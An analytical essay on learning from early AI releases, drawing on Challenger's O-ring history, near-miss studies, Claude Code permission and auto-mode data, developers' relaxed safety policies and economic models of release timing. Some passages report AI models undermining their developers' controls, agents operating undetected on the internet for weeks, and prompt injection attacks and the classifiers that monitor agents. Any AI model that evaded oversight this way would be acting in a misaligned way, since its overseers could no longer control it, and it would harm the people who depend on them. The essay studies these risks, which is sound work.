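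The history of nuclear power complicates the hope that we can learn from early AI accidents without much harm. A developer may regard a failure as small because few people were hurt, while the public may see it as proof that nobody is in control and turn against careful companies along with careless ones. Losing public consent can also lead to deaths. Coal replaced some of the nuclear electricity that countries gave up, and coal smoke kills many more people in an ordinary year than nuclear power does.

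### Who decides how safe is safe enough

AI companies often compare their technology with nuclear power and have borrowed some of its vocabulary. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the companies have adopted the nuclear industry's terms without its discipline. They focus mainly on military AI, but their argument applies more widely.

They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr held that in a democracy experts measure a risk and society decides whether to accept it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. (This is a risk to a person, and should not be confused with the target of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.)

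A safety case is traditionally a documented argument that a system meets a limit someone has already set, for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit itself. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or given a probability. In contrast, an engineer working to the strictest standard level for protective equipment must show that the equipment fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. When a company sets the limit that its own safety case must meet, it decides for the public how much danger is acceptable.

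That criticism is sound, but their picture of nuclear history is too flattering. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Gillespie and colleagues describe it as torn between the two roles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not publish safety goals until 1983, long after companies had ordered the reactors. Most of the public debate about acceptable risk therefore came after the commitment to build them, as is happening with AI.

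Khlaaf and Myers West are also too quick to dismiss as speculative the danger of models undermining their developers' controls. They wrote before the escapes of 2026, in which models were observed doing this. Those escapes do not yet provide a reliable probability, because the next model may behave differently. A regulator could still set the limit first and make the developer show how it estimated the risk. If the developer couldn't produce a credible estimate, the regulator could refuse permission for the next step up in scale. Nobody refused permission when electricity companies began ordering reactors several times larger than any they had run.

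## Whether uneventful use leads people to accept more risk

Engineers saw a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 and another at the Ignalina nuclear plant in 1983. Neither plant had a disaster, and both kept running. Critics of early wide release expect a similar pattern with AI, arguing that long use without a disaster makes people comfortable with a system even though it has become no safer.

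Users may stop checking what a system does, and developers may lower their own standards. Society may also come to depend on systems it would never have approved in advance. If any of these effects is large, a developer could learn a lot from a release that still increases the overall danger.

Trust can reasonably grow with experience. Someone who has used a calculator for years without an error is right to stop checking its sums. The critics therefore have to show that trust grows faster than the evidence justifies.

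### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, the second as a backup to the first.

NASA had known for more than four years before the Challenger accident that hot gas was damaging the rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. The design allowed for no damage, but engineers found an eroded ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. On a flight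 in April 1985, the first ring in one joint didn't seal and the backup began to erode. NASA then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

One ring had eroded by a third of its radius. A test suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman rejected this use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. He argued that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its intended load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any cracks. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to say why it had stopped at a third, or whether it would stop there next time. Feynman compared relying on earlier flights to playing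 Russian roulette and taking comfort from having survived the first shot.

Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Suppose that someone had thought these two estimates equally likely before the first flight. After *n* safe flights, the probability that the engineers were right is

$$\frac{0.99^n}{0.99^n+0.99999^n}$$

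The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident should have lowered an undecided person's confidence in the engineers' figure only from 50% to 44%. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

The uneventful flights provided a useful warning only when compared with the flights that had ring damage. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Rings had suffered damage in both cool and warm weather, so the damaged flights alone showed no clear pattern. The commission looked at all 24 flights. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

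The air temperature was 36°F when Challenger took off. Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but its managers overruled their engineers and withdrew the advice. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about this advice or the recent history of damage. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

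In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had happened at NASA the normalisation of deviance. After each flight, managers had reviewed the damage, followed their procedures and found an engineering argument for flying again, and each acceptance became the starting point for the next. Vaughan did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The commission was harsher on the managers, with reason, since NASA had played down the problem in briefings. But if Vaughan is even partly right, it isn't enough for an AI company to follow its own safety rules, because people can follow rules carefully while gradually accepting more risk.

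### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people learn from disasters that only luck prevented. In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and only the manager who had failed received different ratings. Students made this mistake, and so did NASA employees and contractors.

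In later studies, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving with a storm on the way. Some knew that the rover had come safely through earlier storms. According to the researchers' 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, a severe storm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on had a 38% chance of ending in disaster. Three quarters of the participants who knew about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

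People can reasonably lower their estimate of a risk after good news like this. If storms wreck the wheels 40% of the time, a rover would survive three in a row only about one time in five, so three survivals are some reason to doubt the 40% figure. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability. Publishing failure rates may therefore not be enough to keep users careful, since people may know the right number and still act as if it were lower.

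*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar effect with natural disasters. According to a Newswise release, the effect appeared in professional risk experts as well as the general public.

Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, asked people about hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs. Participants took more risks when they saw an earlier event as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. A hurricane that leaves a house untouched may convince the owner that the house is sturdy. If it also drops a tree on an empty car next door, the owner is more likely to think about what would have happened to someone inside.

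These studies mostly used imagined situations, and the same few researchers ran them all, so they aren't independent replications. Still, the effect in the rover experiment was very large, and the Challenger disaster suggests that experts can make the same mistake when lives are at stake.

### How closely people watch AI agents

The best data on AI comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, but users could approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten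 times.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, and reading hundreds of trivial commands is a poor use of attention. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more help, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also be the ones who trusted the agent most from the start.

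Anthropic also had Claude judge from the session records why people interrupted, and the results make the company's explanation less reassuring. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Users who interrupt often because they care about getting the work done could still miss a harmful command.

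Anthropic later tested that directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

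The critics would predict that decline, though tiredness could also have caused it. The testers were working on practice projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own code was at risk. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do pay attention to some of its requests.

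The company was arguing for a new default called auto mode, in which an automatic classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Adding a human reviewer would hardly have helped, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, well below their overall rejection rate of 13.6%. The classifier and the testers apparently tended to miss the same commands.

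Manual review let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as auto mode. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under manual review. That margin is comfortable enough that the new default is not careless, but it makes leaving an agent alone for hours practical. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

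Users' own settings are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but many users had gone further and stopped the agent from asking.

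Controlled studies of AI advice have found similar effects. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality, and those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, who were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

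Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Rehberger is concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Companies let agents act on such material, usually nothing bad happens, and they start to mistake the absence of successful attacks for security. The comparison with Challenger fits because security engineers have long held that programs should not trust outside input, much as the shuttle's designers had ruled out erosion. An uneventful record is also even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than from accidental faults, because attackers can wait until agents have access to something valuable.

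Anthropic commissioned a test of this danger, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode. The rule of three would put the success rate below 1 in 240 if the trials were independent, but the testers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. They had also designed the attacks to work against an older model, while a determined attacker would study the current one.

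### When developers lower their own standards

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

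This is a lower standard, but it isn't clearly a case of normalised deviance. NASA grew used to a known defect, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of its rivals. Competition and familiarity with a risk can still reinforce each other, since a safeguard is easier to give up when nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a similar provision since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it publicly announces the change and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

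Both companies judge their decisions partly by marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others already create. This is sensible in some cases. If any library has the instructions for making a poison, a chatbot that refuses to repeat them protects hardly anyone.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects to using marginal risk to justify dangers that would otherwise be unacceptable. If a biology laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, he argues, its work doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. He also points out that a company can make the marginal risk of each step look smaller by taking more, smaller steps. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, it more than triples in a year, even though no single step looks serious. OpenAI compared each GPT-2 model only with the one before it, which had the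 same weakness.

Krueger first argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share of the risk could not be very small. A reader answered with an example. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the first such system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is

$$(1-0.2^3)\times 0.9\approx 89\%$$

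With only two developers it would be (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points. Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple.

The correction strengthens his main objection. Each of the three companies could truthfully say that it added less than three percentage points, but together they would create an 89% chance of killing everyone. The companies' best reply is that stopping alone would achieve little. That is true in this example, but it is a reason to seek an agreement in which all three stop. A company that considers only its own marginal risk will overlook the value of such an agreement.

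### Systems that are hard to give up

There is less evidence on society's dependence. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. It also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But people may use a tool heavily because it is good, without depending on it. Taking the tool away is a better test of dependence. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, it met enough resistance that it brought the model back, despite knowing that the model was worse for vulnerable users.

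People may also lose the skills they need to work without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, withdrawing a faulty system would itself put patients at risk, so regulators would have a reason to tolerate faults they would have rejected at the start.

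### Incidents that made people more careful

Visible failures can make people more cautious. OpenAI went ahead with cybersecurity tests in July 2026 although staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, with no resulting harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This fits the findings of Tinsley and colleagues, because the May incidents were easy to see as disasters that didn't happen, whereas the July attack had a victim. However, OpenAI may have been responding more to bad publicity than to a new view of the risk.

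Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice president of strategic futures, publicly called it "exceptionally troubling" that agents had operated undetected for weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In October, people who had recently left AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, according to KSAT. California's expert group recommended much stricter rules in November. New York's AI safety law is weaker evidence of a reaction, because legislators had passed it before the attack.

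Such caution may not last. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joints. It then grew used to a different defect, foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle during launch. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people.

A simple model shows how both effects can operate in the same organisation. Suppose people check every action at first, then check 1% less often after each day without a failure. A failure makes them check every action again. After *n* consecutive days without a failure, they check 0.99ⁿ of actions.

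| Days between failures | Share of actions checked when the next failure comes | Failures a year | Unchecked failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | Almost none | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Making the system ten times more reliable, from a failure every 30 days to one every 300, cuts unchecked failures by less than two thirds, because people check less when failures are rarer. The benefit would disappear completely only if the rarer failures were also much worse, which is a real possibility when developers give a trusted system more power.

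The 1% is invented, but companies could measure the real figure. Airport security systems add false images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and record what they miss. An AI company could similarly show users harmless imitations of dangerous commands and vary at random how often each person sees them. If people who see more imitations catch a larger share of them, then encountering danger makes people more careful. Testing the same people again after a night's sleep would help separate tiredness from misplaced trust, since only tiredness should wear off overnight. Anthropic could also check whether its existing users switched off permission checks less often in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack and, if so, how soon they returned to their old habits.

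The most useful record an AI developer could publish would be a dated list of every safety requirement it relaxed or waived, with the reason it gave at the time. Outsiders could then see whether the changes followed new evidence, a rival's launch or a long period without trouble. NASA kept records of its launch waivers, but the public didn't learn how many there had been until after the accident.

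## Calculations of when early release pays

Three published models give different answers about when to release a risky technology. A model of driverless cars supports early release, a model of AI adoption, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, supports waiting, and a third, by the economist Joshua Gans, can support either. Their results differ mostly because they use different assumptions about how people find out that something is harmful.

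### Driverless cars that are already safer than people

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used 500 scenarios to estimate how many lives would be lost by keeping driverless cars off American roads until the cars were nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early release | Late release |
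|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) from | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles from | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it also saved more in the short run. The basic calculation for any one year is

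$$\text{lives saved}=\text{deaths without the cars}\times\text{share of miles}\times\text{reduction in risk}$$

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With that number of deaths, cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would save 370 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would save more than 26,000.

The cars reduce risk from the first day, so early release saves lives in this model even if the cars do not improve with use. In the table, the late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones, but they start reaching customers 20 years later. The earlier start therefore probably accounts for most of the 520,000 additional lives saved.

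RAND also argues that cars improve faster the more they drive. Its model doesn't test this, because users choose how quickly the cars improve and the model calculates the consequences (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Kalra and Groves found that waiting might do about as well if cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but they thought such improvement implausible. Waymo has since come close to achieving it with a fleet of a few thousand cars, though only in the cities it had chosen. Its record weakens the argument that wide use is necessary for learning.

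A rule that allowed driverless cars on the road once they were 10% safer would be hard to enforce. At the American death rate of 2022, showing a 10% improvement in deaths with 95% confidence would take roughly 26 billion miles of driving. For injury crashes, which are much more common, about 90 million miles would be enough. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her spouse ran a driverless-vehicle company when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the work.

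The RAND result depends on self-driving cars replacing more dangerous human drivers. A regulator can compare the cars with human drivers, whose death rate is known, but many AI systems have no such baseline. For example, an agent that can break into other companies' servers doesn't replace a more dangerous way of doing the same job. If a new system adds to the total risk, the last term in the equation is negative and early release causes more deaths.

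### Waiting while society learns

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that every sector of the economy could adopt. It makes production grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

$$G>\mu\,\lambda\,\eta\,L$$

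*G* is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. The right-hand side is the expected loss, which is the product of the probability *μ* that a disaster is coming at all, the yearly rate *λ* at which it would then arrive, the probability *η* that the sector couldn't switch back, and the total future loss *L* from being stuck with the technology.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the probability starts at *μ*₀, then after *t* quiet years it is

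$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}+1-\mu_0}$$

In their example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the table applies their equations to two growth rates for the new one.

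| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, but a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years of delay matter less. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

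The adoption times in the table run to decades largely because the model assumes an average wait of 20 years for a disaster. At the lower growth rate, reducing that wait to two years cuts the time to full adoption from about 43 years to under 12. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, so the model is better evidence for the shape of the adoption path than for how long adoption would take.

The crucial assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Early use then has a downside and teaches nothing, which favours waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, because people can recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. That is true of some AI faults, such as flattery, which Anthropic could test for in 2022, but much less true of the medical spam that OpenAI discovered among GPT-3's customers. Acemoglu and Lensman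 suggest studying experiments in a few sectors as a next step.

### Learning only through use

Sam Altman made the opposite assumption when he said of AI's risks in an interview that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) worked out what follows if Altman is right.

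His model has two periods. In each, full adoption of AI brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ* the technology is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner chooses what share *x* of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out before the second period with probability *x*, so a release to a tenth of the economy has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. The planner gives the second period slightly less weight than the first, using a discount factor *δ*.

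Suppose that adoption is reversible. Full adoption reveals any harm with certainty, and the planner then continues only if there is none. The expected result is

$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

which is positive when

$$\mu<\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

Without learning, the planner would adopt only if *μ* were below *b*/*d*. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, learning raises this limit from 25% to about 39%. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 35% expects a loss in the first period but should still release, because the expected benefit of using the technology in the second period if it proves harmless outweighs that loss.

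If adoption is irreversible, the share that adopts in the first period must keep using the technology in the second, even if it proves harmful. The table uses the same numbers and shows the best first-period share in each case.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody can learn | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
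| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's draft. Some of the draft's limits contain algebra errors, but his main conclusions hold. Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner start smaller, while a mildly pessimistic one still releases to part of the economy to learn. Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can find the harm without any release. Lab learning gives no reason to adopt early, and if adoption is irreversible, it gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

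The reversible column contains only 0% and 100% because Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use. This is the assumption that favours wide release over limited release, and it is wrong for many faults. Once a fairly common fault has appeared, further use causes more harm but adds little information about the fault.

Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this. In their preprint, a test on *m* users produces useful information with probability

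$$\left(\frac{m}{\kappa}\right)^{a}$$

up to a limit of *κ* users, at which it is certain. The exponent *a* is less than 1, so the first users teach the most. With *κ* = 10,000 and *a* = ½, 100 users would give a 10% chance of learning something and 2,500 would give a 50% chance. When the expected harm of an immediate full release outweighs its benefit, the best test never includes more than *κ* people. Wide release is necessary for learning only if *κ* is close to the whole population, which might be true of effects on elections or on the job market. Gans himself recommended something more modest than full adoption in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which calls for small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

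People probably learn about most technologies both from use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It assumes that nobody can reverse an increase in scale, and that the developer gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. Under these assumptions, the best policy in the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The limit allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the product, as seems to be the case with emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper gives no figure for how fast AI should be allowed to expand.

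### A two-period example

The following numbers are invented, but they make it possible to change one assumption at a time. A developer plans a full release that will bring a benefit *B* of 100. There is a 10% chance (*h*) that the system has a hidden fault, in which case the full release will do damage *D* of 500. The developer can wait and then release fully, which has an expected value of

$$B-hD=100-0.1\times500=50$$

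Or it can first make a small release, which brings no benefit of its own. If the fault exists, this release does damage *S* of 40 and reveals the fault with probability *v*, here 60%. The developer then cancels the full release, which gives up 100 but avoids 500. The expected value is

$$B-hD-hS+hv(D-B)=50-4+24=70$$

Releasing first is better whenever

$$v(D-B)>S$$

With these numbers, the small release is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the fault. The probability that the fault exists, *h*, doesn't affect this threshold, because the small release causes or prevents damage only when there is a fault. But *h* does affect whether the developer should go ahead at all. If *h* were 25%, a full release after waiting would lose 25 on average, so abandoning the system would be better. A small release followed by a decision would still be worth 25.

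| What changes | Wait, then release fully | Small release first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 |
| The small release reveals the fault 5% of the time | 50 | 48 |
| Nobody can stop the harm after finding the fault | 50 | 46 |
| Tests without any release find the fault half the time | 70 | 70 |
| The full release of a faulty system does damage of 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| The full system also has a 10% chance of a new fault | 0 | 20 |

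The row on stopping the harm describes a model whose weights have leaked, but it applies equally to a company that finds a fault and continues, as OpenAI did when its agents reached the internet in May 2026.

The row on tests matters most for deciding between Gans's assumption and Acemoglu and Lensman's. The small release still finds 60% of faults, but tests alone now find 50%, so the release adds only ten percentage points, just enough to offset the damage it does. Developers who want to justify an early release therefore need to show what it reveals that good testing would miss, not just list everything users found. For ordinary chat, replaying old conversations already finds some of the same faults.

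The row with damage of 1,000 is the best case for OpenAI's policy, because finding a shared fault early is worth more if later systems can do much more harm than early ones. But a stronger system may have faults that the weaker one lacked. In the last row, the new fault does damage of 500 and never occurs together with the old one. The small release is still ahead by 20, but it gives no warning of the new fault. Suppose a special test would catch the new fault half the time, and the developer skips it because the small release went well. Waiting and running the test would be worth 20, the same as the small release without the test, so the developer's overconfidence would cancel the small release's advantage.

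### Rivals and bystanders

None of the three models includes a race between developers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, but each firm decides as if the others didn't exist. In the example, the small release is worth 20 more than waiting. That advantage would disappear if the release prompted a rival to launch a careless system that added four percentage points to the chance of another disaster with a loss of 500. Economists have begun to study part of this problem, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects AI regulation.

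The models also assume that whoever discovers a harm will respond sensibly, but a developer may profit from ignoring it. If the developer in the example bore only a tenth of the damage, a faulty full release would cost it 50 and earn it 100. It would go ahead even after the small release had revealed the fault, so the small release would protect nobody. The usual remedy is to tax the damage, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that this fails when developers are more optimistic than the public and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. They recommend letting the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited test first, and then whether the results justify a wider release.

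These calculations include harm to people who never chose the risk only as part of a total. Suppose human drivers would have killed 100 people and self-driving cars that are 10% safer kill 90. Some of those 90 may be pedestrians who would have survived among human drivers. RAND's model correctly gives a net saving of ten lives, but that total doesn't show whether anyone was entitled to make that exchange on the pedestrians' behalf.
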